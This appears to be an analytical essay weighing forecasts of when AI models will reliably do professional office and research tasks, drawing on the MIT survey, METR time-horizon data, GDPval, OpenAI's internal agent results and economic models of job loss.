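There is some reason to think it wasn't. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the *reasoning models*, which companies train to work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different growth curves predicted results they hadn't been fitted to, on four measures of AI capability. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. The survey's five quarters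 include this change, so 0.411 is too high for the years that follow if the change was a one-time gain, but may be about right or too low if it was the start of a faster period.

### The case for a slowdown

Mertens and colleagues think a slowdown is more likely than a speed-up. Companies have already increased the computing power used to train frontier models by several orders of magnitude, and each further increase costs more. They also cite physical limits on improving chips and signs that algorithmic progress is slowing.

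Another argument for a slowdown uses METR's data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the task horizons of 15 frontier models, the latest released in November 2025. The curve's *inflection point*, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

The two groups disagree partly because they measure errors differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so every doubling since 2019 counts equally. Ge and colleagues fit the horizon in minutes, so the last few models largely determine the shape of their curve, and being wrong about GPT-2 by a factor of 50 would add almost nothing to its total error. Their curve typically misses by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair,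 since METR's method doesn't minimize errors in minutes.

We can now test the S-curve on newer models. A curve of this kind reaches exactly half its ceiling at the inflection point. On METR's older suite, OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) had a horizon of 138 minutes, so the ceiling should be between three and four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as the last model in the fit, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on that suite. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours on the newer suite, and the lower end of its confidence interval is 5 hours. The simple S-curve was therefore wrong, or very nearly so, by the time it was published.

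Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, in which the horizon *h* of a model released at date *R* is the product of two parts:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(R)\,\bigl[1 + \gamma_2\, r(R)\bigr]$$

Here *b* is the ability of the underlying language model, *r* is what reasoning adds, and each follows its own S-curve. The estimated inflection points are November 2024 for *b* and June 2026 for *r*. The paper proves that a product of S-curves that start at different times grows roughly exponentially until the last one passes its inflection point, and then levels off. On this view, METR's straight line reflects a series of breakthroughs, each driving growth as the effect of the previous one slows, and the trend will continue only if there are more breakthroughs.

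This model and METR's original trend give similar forecasts until July 2026, after which the model levels off. Both forecasts were too low well before then. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 138 minutes gives about seven hours in July 2026, or ten and a half starting from its horizon on the newer suite. Opus 4.6 had already passed both figures in February, by METR's central estimate. Horizons show no sign of leveling off in METR's November update, though only a few months had passed since the two forecasts were due to diverge.

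The numbers have proved inaccurate, but Ge and colleagues say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are rather than to make a rigorous forecast. Their point about breakthroughs is harder to dismiss, because the MIT trend covers a period in which reasoning improved quickly, and the survey has no evidence on whether something else will sustain the trend when those gains run out.

### The case for a speed-up

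The best evidence for faster progress appeared four months after the July version of the MIT paper. METR spent about eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, interviewing Anthropic staff and examining the company's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

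The main public figure comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is less certain overall than the interval suggests and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't start growing faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes roughly 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it considers this number very uncertain.

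METR's baseline covers almost the same period as the MIT survey's five quarters. If progress on office tasks sped up as much as progress on Anthropic's benchmarks did, one could multiply 0.411 by 1.9.

There are good reasons to be cautious about doing so. The index mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and METR warns that it might overstate the improvement. Companies can train models by trial and error on such tasks, which is harder for tasks like writing a competitor report. METR also notes that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. The evidence also comes from only one company.

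Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic was allowed to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own researchers disagreed about some of the evidence. The public can see the weakest evidence, informal polls in which employees said the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR gives these answers very little weight, partly because individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the whole company.

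METR's public tests don't clearly show the acceleration. The publicly available models that Kinniment and colleagues evaluated for the November update have a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is between METR's January estimates for models since 2023 (4.3 months) and since 2024 (2.9 months). If the pace had doubled everywhere in late 2025, the doubling time should have fallen well below both estimates. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, so it was well above 1 even without them.

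METR's findings on limits to future growth conflict with the expectations of Mertens and colleagues. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. The finding also covers only a year, while the forecast runs to 2035.

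### Is the forecast an upper bound?

The next table shows how different rates of progress would affect the survey's median task. Every row uses the MIT equation until October 2025 and then changes the yearly gain. The rows for 1.5 and 2.8 times the old pace correspond to METR's confidence interval. None of these scenarios comes from Mertens and colleagues or from METR.

| Pace after October 2025 | Success rate, spring 2030 | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
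|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 86% | early 2032 | autumn 2035 | autumn 2043 | early 2055 |
| Unchanged | 94% | late 2028 | autumn 2030 | autumn 2034 | spring 2040 |
| 1.5 times | 97% | late 2027 | early 2029 | autumn 2031 | mid-2035 |
| Double | 99% | spring 2027 | spring 2028 | spring 2030 | early 2033 |
| 2.8 times | 99.8% | late 2026 | mid-2027 | late 2028 | late 2030 |

If the pace doubled in October 2025, models would reach 99% on the median task four and a half years earlier than in the MIT projection. Even on five-day tasks, they would reach about 98% in the spring of 2030, above the top of the published range. The projection assumes a constant pace, so it is not an upper bound in the ordinary sense. Mertens and colleagues call it one because they consider a slowdown more likely than a speed-up. That opinion was defensible in July but is harder to defend after METR's November findings,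 even if only half of the acceleration carries over to office work.

Errors in the ratings, which hide part of each year's improvement, point the same way.

The forecast for 2030 depends much less on the pace of progress than the one for 2035. If progress continues at anywhere from half to double the old pace, the median task's success rate in the spring of 2030 ranges only from 86% to 99%, so in most plausible scenarios models will do most such tasks acceptably by then. The date when they reach 99% varies by more than thirteen years, from 2030 to 2043. That uncertainty matters mainly to an employer who needs to stop checking drafts.

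### AI 2027 and the MIT forecast

Mertens and colleagues describe their projections as less extreme than scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In that scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and progress speeds up so much that AI soon surpasses people at nearly everything. The scenario is mainly about AI research, but fully automating that research would presumably make models better at office tasks too.

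For the median task to reach 99% by the end of 2027, the log-odds would have to rise by 1.65 a year from October 2025. That is four times the MIT estimate, and more than the threefold speed-up at the top of the range METR considers plausible. So even on a generous reading, the current acceleration isn't enough for *AI 2027* and would have to increase.

Some people expect that. thezvi considers METR's finding several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and he quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. METR's evidence for this is weaker than its evidence that progress has already sped up. Staff told METR that research goes faster mainly because AI assists people, not because it works on its own, though there are signs that fully autonomous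 work will soon matter more. A good assistant can double the speed of research while leaving the remaining steps to people, and those steps limit any further speedup.

### How earlier forecasts fared

The MIT forecast is too recent to have a track record, but people have been forecasting METR's task horizons since early 2025.

Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports METR's original extrapolation that models would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. The extrapolation's seven-month doubling time implied a horizon of a little over three hours by February 2026, but Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at that point. If the recent doubling time holds, models will reach a one-month horizon about a year and a half before the early end of METR's range.

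In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, which was probably too low as well. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours by the spring, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months the horizon would pass 24 hours roughly two months later. Horizons that long are hard to measure, but it is fairly clear that the forecast erred on the low side. The growth curves that Ge and colleagues published in February were also too low. According to thezvi, METR's team didn't expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic either.

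These four failures are not independent. Three of them concern the same benchmark and largely the same models, so a fault in METR's longer tasks would affect all three. People are also more likely to write about a forecast that missed than about one that came true. Still, METR's original extrapolation continued a measured trend at a constant rate, as Mertens and colleagues do, and within a year it was much too slow. That is a reason not to treat a constant trend as the fast end of what could happen.

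If the MIT trend has held since August 2025, the best models at the end of 2026 should have a success rate of 80% on the median task. The rate should be about 87% if the pace doubled in October 2025, and about 76% if it halved. A few thousand new ratings of current models on the same cases would be enough to distinguish these three possibilities.

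## Whether the test tasks stand for professional work

A forecast based on METR's tasks or the MIT survey applies to the analyst's report only if models do about as well on her real work as on test tasks of the same length. If they do worse, near-perfect performance will arrive later than forecast, and how much later depends on the kind of gap.

Some gaps between test tasks and professional work only cause a delay. If the log-odds of success are always 1 lower on the real report than on the test, models reach any given success rate on the real report about six months later at METR's pace (a release-date trend of 2.0 a year) and about two and a half years later at the MIT survey's pace of 0.41 a year. Other gaps limit the success rate. If one report in ten depends on something nobody tells the model, the model can't succeed on more than 90% of reports until someone supplies that information.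 A gap can also widen if models improve faster on tests than on real work.

### What an office adds to a task

The newsletter Understanding AI describes the tasks in METR's suite, like those in most AI benchmarks, as well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. A market analyst's report is often none of these. Her manager may ask for "something on the competitors before Thursday". She knows that he mainly cares about prices, that last quarter's figure for one rival was wrong, and that the sales team has newer data if someone asks for it. On Wednesday he may ask her to add another competitor. She can't take back a wrong figure once it reaches a client, and it may never become clear whether she read the market correctly.

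Her employer can fix part of this by giving the model access to email and old reports. Results that nobody can check are harder to deal with. Tasks that a computer can score are the easiest to put in a test and to train on, so tests tend to overrepresent the work on which models improve fastest.

### How realistic METR's tasks are

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, bases his critique partly on METR's own list of differences between its test tasks and professional work, published with its first paper. Software scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgments. The model never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require it to use a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize a single mistake. The environment changes only if the model changes it.

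METR scored its tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, and no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. But the messier tasks were also longer, which explains part of the low score, since the best model at the time had a horizon of only about an hour. Kwa and colleagues also found that success rose at a similar pace on both halves. Messiness therefore seems to delay success rather than limit it, at least on tasks that software can score, which are the only kind in the suite.

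Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. Of the 170 original tasks, 97 came from a collection called HCAST, and he could identify 35 of the 46 task families they belong to. Eleven of those families have public solutions, and another ten have public tasks but no public solutions. This probably inflated the horizons. It explains their growth less well, because older models could have learned from many of the same pages, although larger models tend to memorize more.

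His complaint about pay is less convincing. METR paid the people it timed $50–100 an hour, which rewarded slow work and would make tasks look longer than they are, but it also paid bonuses for success and for being the fastest. Suppose a task takes people four hours on average and pays $80 an hour. The success bonus is half the hourly rate times the average time, or $160, and the fastest person gets a further bonus of the full rate times the average time, or $320. Someone who succeeds in eight hours earns $800, while someone who finishes first in two hours earns $640. Working slowly is worthwhile only for someone who has no other use for the extra six hours. Even if people did work slowly, they would have lengthened all the horizons by a similar factor and left the doubling time unchanged.

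OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and the models' success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software work, according to METR's January note on the limits of the method (METR, 2026). Price should be a decent guide to how long a job takes, so the success-duration curve for these jobs would be nearly flat, as in the MIT survey. The reason was still unclear to the note's author. Freelance prices may be a poor measure of hours, which would flatten the curve in the same way as raters' errors about duration. But METR's steep slope may also be specific to the kind of task METR builds, and not hold even for other software work.

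METR's July 2025 comparison of horizons across domains found far shorter horizons for using a computer by sight than for software. It can't settle this question because, as Mertens and colleagues point out, it doesn't report the shape of the curves in each domain. Still, the differences in horizon length alone are large enough to matter to an employer. An agent is limited by the shorter horizon if it has to click through an old accounting program, but not if it can read the analyst's spreadsheets through code. The gap is larger still for physical work. METR's note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

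### What the MIT cases leave out

The MIT survey covers far more occupations, but its cases differ more from real work in other ways. The models answered each 150-word case once, with default settings and all the facts supplied. They could not open files, run code, ask a question or revise, so the survey tested chatbots rather than agents. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the design excludes tasks that depend on editing files or repeated exchanges with other people.

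These choices affect the success rate in opposite directions. The lack of tools made the models look worse than they are, since an agent could have caught the mistake about the half plate of calamari by adding up the bill again. Supplying all the information made them look better, because the analyst spends most of her day finding and reconciling figures, and a 150-word version of her report could hold perhaps half a dozen, already reconciled.

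A test case can cover only a small part of a job, as the job families with the highest success rates show. Models succeeded most often in installation, maintenance and repair (69.0%) and in construction (68.4%), and least often in law (49.8%). These rates don't show that AI is closer to replacing mechanics than lawyers. The researchers kept tasks that are only partly text-based and then wrote cases that could be answered with text alone, so the 69% measures success at the paperwork around a repair.

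#### A 20-hour task in 700 words

Raters estimated that cases in computer and mathematical occupations take a person 20 hours on average, yet a complete answer has at most 700 words, which a competent person can write in an hour or two. The remaining time might go into thinking, which would make these cases real 20-hour tasks. But raters may also have counted meetings and research that the task involves in real life but that the prompt had made unnecessary. Or they may have estimated the time for the full product, such as the handbook and slides for a nine-month training program, when the model only had to write an outline.

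In the last two situations the model did a shorter task than the one recorded. The difference is probably greatest for the longest tasks, because 150 words can fully describe a five-minute task. Suppose cases recorded as 1, 10 and 100 hours actually contained 40 minutes, 2 hours and 6 hours of work. Each tenfold increase in recorded duration would then be only a threefold increase in work, and the measured slope of −0.27 would correspond to a true slope of −0.57. Random errors in duration and rating flatten the curve further.

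Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit, which should have made the curve steeper, rarely mattered because 84% of answers were under 600 words. That isn't strong evidence, since models that know about a limit may aim well below it. Still, raters accepted a large share of the answers to week-long tasks, which suggests they judged many of them as good outlines.

Nearly all raters estimated the duration after reading five answers, so the answers may have shaped their idea of the task. The researchers checked this by leaving out a pilot group that had estimated the duration before reading the answers, and their results held. But the pilot was only 0.6% of the data, so dropping it would have changed little even if the order of the questions mattered a lot.

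The forecast of 99% success on the median task by 2034 is best read as applying to short, well-prepared writing tasks. A chatbot like those in the survey would take longer to reach that rate on entire long tasks, including the research. But firms now give such work to agents that can do some of the research, and the survey provides no evidence on how fast those agents are improving.

### Tests closer to paid work

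Mertens and colleagues name GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, as the closest comparison to their own survey. Its tasks come from experienced professionals in 44 occupations and include the files a professional would work from. The model has to deliver a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and other experts in the occupation compare it with a professional's version without knowing which is which. In the first results, experts judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026).

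From the first of these models to the last, the log-odds rose by about 1.7 in seven months, roughly seven times as fast as in the MIT survey. This probably overstates the progress somewhat, because OpenAI tested its own models on its own benchmark, and companies work hardest on the tests they publish. But GDPval tasks include files and tools, while the survey's tasks consist of a paragraph of text. If the MIT forecast was too optimistic because the files were missing, progress should have been slower on GDPval than in the survey.

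The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, produced very different results. It consists of 240 complete freelance projects, including animations, architectural drawings and product designs, which had taken freelancers 29 hours on average. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version in place of the freelancer's. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

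Missing context can't explain such a low score, because the agents received the client's brief and files, and the projects didn't require talking to the client. The projects were longer than GDPval's tasks, and many were in visual formats, where METR's cross-domain comparison also found models far behind. Agents also often delivered incomplete or unusable files, and a client can't use an animation that is nine-tenths finished the way a manager can use a report with a weak section. The 2.5% predates most of the models discussed here and is a poor guide to how models do on text-based work. But it shows how far behind models still were on some paid computer work at a time when experts preferred or accepted almost half of the best model's GDPval answers.

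METR asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source program, to review code written by AI. In results published in March 2026, four maintainers from three projects reviewed almost 300 changes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests. They also rejected around a third of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted, and METR's estimate adjusts for this. Unlike a human contributor, the AI couldn't revise its code after the review.

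If maintainers always rejected half of what passes the tests, a model that passed every test would still succeed only 50% of the time. The date of near-perfect performance would then depend entirely on how fast that rejection rate fell. METR found tentative signs that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than test scores, but it compared models only from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had few reviewers, so the difference could be chance. Many rejections concern things a model can learn, such as a project's style, so there is no reason to think the share will stay at half.

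### Work that calls for judgment

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that software can't grade well. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers judged the evaluations and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which relies on reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The same article reports that newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. It doesn't explain how this fits with none of the designs being useful. Perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard without being worth running, in which case the models' judgment is improving but not yet enough to produce useful designs. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so nobody can yet calculate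 a doubling time for them.

METR has also tested AI models on an open-ended task whose result a computer can measure. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 successive improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes how METR let six models try to improve on a recent record, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster.

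METR estimates that even a 1% gain takes people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. Up to a budget of about $3,300, or roughly 21 hours of human work, the best agent was cheaper than a person for the same improvement. Beyond that, people got more for the money. METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle but that many weren't very original.

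Most of the human time in the speedrun went into ideas that failed. A 99% success rate isn't a sensible goal for work like this, whether people or AI do it. The employer cares about the value of the occasional success, which a forecast of near-perfect performance does little to predict.

### Task horizons on real research work

The most direct evidence on real work comes from OpenAI, which measures how its agents do on tasks that its own researchers give them. According to its September post, an AI classifier judges the outcome of each task and estimates how long a person would have taken. The analysis leaves out tasks with unclear outcomes, which are presumably the hardest to check, so the success rates may overstate how well the agents do across all tasks.

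Success rates differ greatly between kinds of work. According to OpenAI's November post, its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between August and October they succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, adds rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which models are trained or tested. Monitoring tasks may simply be shorter than coding tasks, but the range is so wide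 that an average for "research work" would mislead anyone planning for a particular job.

#### Naam's argument

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to argue that benchmark horizons are badly misleading about real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. By his count, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and the original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

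The benchmark horizons in Naam's comparison are themselves estimates. He derives the horizons of current models from Epoch AI's general capabilities index, using the rule that five points on the index correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon. This gives about nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he uses is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. The gaps are about 15-fold and 27-fold when measured against that figure, though it belongs to an older model.

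People who use METR's chart had expected part of the gap. METR's durations are for skilled newcomers, and Naam reports an estimate that someone who knows the work well can be up to ten times faster. According to Naam, *AI 2027* also says that benchmark times and real times could differ a good deal. If the full factor of ten applied to OpenAI's researchers, it would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. At METR's recent doubling time, the AI time horizon on real work would then be only about six months behind the horizon on benchmarks, provided that both grow at the same rate.

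Naam's stronger claim is that it doesn't. One can check this roughly with the four success rates that OpenAI published for March and October, by drawing a straight line in log-odds through each month's two figures. (The tasks in each group are treated here as if they all had the group's middle duration on a logarithmic scale, or about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes.)

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
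|---|---|---|
| Success rate, 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success rate, 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied slope | −2.3 | −1.5 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's and has hardly grown. At the rate in the table, it would take about 19 months to double. The 50% horizon doubled every five months, slower than the 3.6 months in METR's November update. So the gap between the horizons on OpenAI's own work and on METR's tasks seems to be widening at both levels.

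But the success rate on tasks of a given length rose quickly. The log-odds of success rose by 1.8 a year for the shorter group and 2.2 for the longer one, compared with 2.0 implied by METR's slope and recent doubling time, and 0.41 in the MIT survey. So for predicting when models will master a day-long task, the data Naam uses to show slow progress look about as fast as METR's. The slope is also close to that of individual models in METR's suite, which suggests that a steep curve is not only an artifact of tidy test tasks.

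The two readings differ because of how agents perform on short tasks. The lines for March and October meet at about eight minutes, so if they hold for tasks that short, agents became no more reliable on eight-minute tasks in those seven months. Naam's unadjusted figure is below 16 minutes, which would fit with agents failing short tasks even more often than the line predicts.

Some of those failures may have little to do with the agent's ability, because researchers sometimes make ambiguous or impossible requests and the agent's tools can break. If such problems ruin 10% of tasks regardless of length, excluding those tasks would raise the 80% horizon in October from 16 minutes to 26 and shorten its doubling time from 19 months to about nine. Naam makes a similar correction and says his conclusions still hold. They hold here too, since nine months is still much longer than 3.6, but this growth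 rate isn't a firm basis for a forecast if one small assumption can double it.

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and this affects every reading of these data. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose. They may have learned what the agents are good at, which would exaggerate progress. But OpenAI's September post describes a shift toward higher-level work, which would hide some of the progress.

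The other problem is what counts as success. TechRadar reports that work that seems complete can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of work to correct, and a classifier may miss some of them. On the other hand, the November rates cover only tasks that agents finished on their own. In the September data, a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so agents with some supervision probably finish many more. That may be why 27 of 28 researchers in an informal poll reported by Infobae said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

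Google published results for only one period, so they can't be used to measure growth there. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's real work.

### Which way the gaps push the date

For technical work, a rough comparison suggests that models would reach 99% success on real tasks about a year later than on test tasks of similar length. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours in the spring of 2026. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the log-odds of success fall by 2 for each tenfold increase in task length, models would reach 99% on METR-like tasks of 5 hours 40 minutes around the beginning of 2028. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of real tasks of about that length in October 2026. If their log-odds of success keep rising by 2.2 a year, they would reach 80% in autumn 2027, 95% in the middle of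 2028 and 99% in early 2029. That is still several years before the MIT projection of early 2035 for tasks of similar length.

The date for 80% is much more reliable than the date for 99%. If ambiguous requests, broken tools and missing information ruin even 5% of tasks, agents won't reach 99% in 2029 or later until someone fixes these problems. Better models may help, for instance by asking when a request is unclear, but employers will have to fix the rest. The apparent lack of progress on very short tasks suggests that these failures may not disappear as horizons grow.

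The MIT projection has errors in both directions. Real tasks require finding information that the survey supplied, which moves the date later. Agents with tools move it earlier, and rapid progress on GDPval and at OpenAI suggests that this second effect is larger where people can write the task down and recognize a good result. The analyst's report partly meets those conditions. A model can learn from computer-scored tests how to reconcile figures, and OpenAI's agents already do better at analysis than at building infrastructure.

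On work that requires judgment, such as interpreting the figures in a professional report, tests show that models still perform worse than people. Models have improved somewhat over the past year, but there is no trend that anyone can extrapolate. They will reach near-perfect performance on the whole report later than on its checkable parts, and nobody has the data to say how much later.

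## Whether workers have time to adjust

Mertens and colleagues conclude from their flat curve that workers, firms and governments have several years to prepare. That conclusion needs a chain of claims, most of which go beyond what their survey measured:

- AI gets better at any given task over several years.
- People can predict this well enough to plan for it.
- Employers start to rely on AI some time after it becomes capable.
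- Workers can adjust in less time than this leaves them.
- Governments and firms will use the time.

The survey supports the claim about gradual progress and part of the claim about prediction. The others are about employers, labor markets and politics.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks there is much less time. Westfield's *WFH Is a Bigger Driver of Entry-Level Job Woes Than AI* (2026) cites his warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. When Amodei first gave this warning, in May 2025, he said it could happen within one to five years. He repeated it in a January 2026 essay, adding that AI might be worse for workers than earlier technologies because it covers such a wide range of mental work that people who lose one office job can't easily move to a similar one.

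Mertens and colleagues partly agree with him, warning that workers may not be able to protect themselves by moving to text-based tasks that are currently harder for AI. Their equation shows that such a move would gain workers little time.

### Fewer tasks to move to

In the MIT survey, models' log-odds of success are 0.95 higher on a six-minute task than on a five-day task. For frontier models, the log-odds rise by 0.411 a year on both. So whatever success rate an employer requires, models reach it on five-day tasks only 2.3 years after they reach it on six-minute tasks. For example, models reached 80% on six-minute tasks in late 2025 and at this rate would reach it on five-day tasks in the spring of 2028.

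On METR's curves, the wait is the number of doublings between the two durations, a little over ten, multiplied by the doubling time. (The figures in the table are calculated from the published coefficients.)

| Curve | One task goes from 20% to 80% | Models reach the same success rate on all tasks from 6 minutes to 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| MIT survey | 6.7 years | within 2.3 years |
| METR, doubling every 3.6 months | 1.4 years | within 3.1 years |
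| METR, doubling every 7 months | 2.7 years | within 6 years |

If the MIT curve is right, a worker gets a long warning before AI can do her own task reliably, but soon after that it will do nearly all similar work. On METR's curves, she gets less warning about her own task but has more time to find a harder one. Suppose an analyst who now does mostly hour-long tasks trains for day-long ones. Those tasks are eight times as long, or three doublings, which gains her about eight months on the MIT curve. On METR's curves, she gains 11 months at the recent pace and 21 at the older one.

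Changing fields gives workers only a little more time. Even the largest gap between job families in the survey, the one between repair work and law, equals about two years of progress at the frontier pace.

The estimate of 2.3 years is probably too low, because errors in the survey's durations and ratings make the curve look flatter than it is. If the true slope is around −0.5, the wait would be about three or four years. These figures are also averages, and AI may take much longer to reach near-perfect performance on some tasks that require judgment. The calculation also doesn't cover the more than a third of O\*NET tasks that the survey left out because they have little to do with text. A paralegal could move into that kind of work by becoming an electrician, for example, but that takes years of training.

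### How gradual progress can cost jobs abruptly

An employer can suddenly decide to replace someone's work even if the model improves gradually. If checking a report takes as long as writing it, the analyst's firm has no use for the model's drafts until it can send them out unread, which in the earlier example became worthwhile at a 95% success rate. Her job doesn't change as the model improves from 60% to 94%, but at 95% the firm has a reason to stop giving her the reports.

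Job losses across the economy would be abrupt only if many firms reached that point at about the same time. Suppose their thresholds range from 90% to 98%, depending on how much a bad report costs them. On the MIT curve, models take about four years to get from the lowest threshold to the highest, which would spread the losses out quite well. At METR's recent pace they take ten months, which would hardly spread them out at all.

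#### When only one task is left

Jobs made up of several tasks give firms another reason to wait and then act at once. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, aleximas explains this with a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. In the model, a job consists of *n* tasks, and its output is the product of their qualities, so one badly done task spoils the whole job. The worker divides her time evenly among the tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time she spends on it.

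Now AI takes over *k* of the tasks at quality θ, and she spends the time this frees on the others. Her output rises if

$$\theta > q\left(\frac{n-k}{n}\right)^{(n-k)/k}$$

where *q* is the quality she used to achieve on each task. With five tasks, of which AI takes one, the right-hand side is 0.41*q*. The AI can be less than half as good as she was at that task and still make her more productive, because she does the other four better.

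A reader commenting on the article pointed out that office workers become more and more valuable, then quite suddenly lose that value. The drop comes when AI can do the last task in their job. Firms have a stronger incentive to automate that task than the earlier ones. If automating a task costs the firm $10 million, the investment is much more attractive when it removes the whole job than when 19 other tasks still need a person.

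Nobody has shown that firms behave this way with AI, though it's plausible. The last task left to automate in many office jobs may also be one that AI does badly for a long time, such as persuading a client. aleximas is more worried about truck drivers and warehouse workers, whose jobs have only a few core tasks, than about management consultants, who have at least seven or eight.

#### Recessions

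Firms often put off painful reorganizations until a recession forces them to cut costs. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that nearly all the losses of routine jobs in the United States since the 1980s happened during downturns, although the technology that replaced those jobs improved steadily. If AI follows the same pattern, the layoffs made possible by several years of progress could happen within a few quarters, and a forecast of AI capability wouldn't be enough to predict when.

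Employers' explanations for job cuts are unreliable evidence of whether AI has begun to replace workers. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* reports that employers cited AI for 10% of US job cuts in February 2026, but that some may be "AI-washing", or blaming AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

### What slows employers down

Getting a capable model to do useful work inside a company takes a lot of effort, because someone has to give it access to the firm's information and change how people work. In *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, Krass quotes Neil Thompson, who leads the MIT group, calling this last step "a big deal". Mertens and colleagues expect the costs of this work to burden smaller firms most.

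Thompson and his colleague Martin Fleming also argue that automating all of a task is often too expensive even when it is technically possible. They studied computer vision, where a firm might have to build a system for its own products, and estimated that automation was worthwhile for tasks that make up less than 4% of US labor compensation. That figure probably doesn't apply to writing reports. Krass notes that spreading development costs over many users makes more tasks worth automating, and a general-purpose language model has millions of users.

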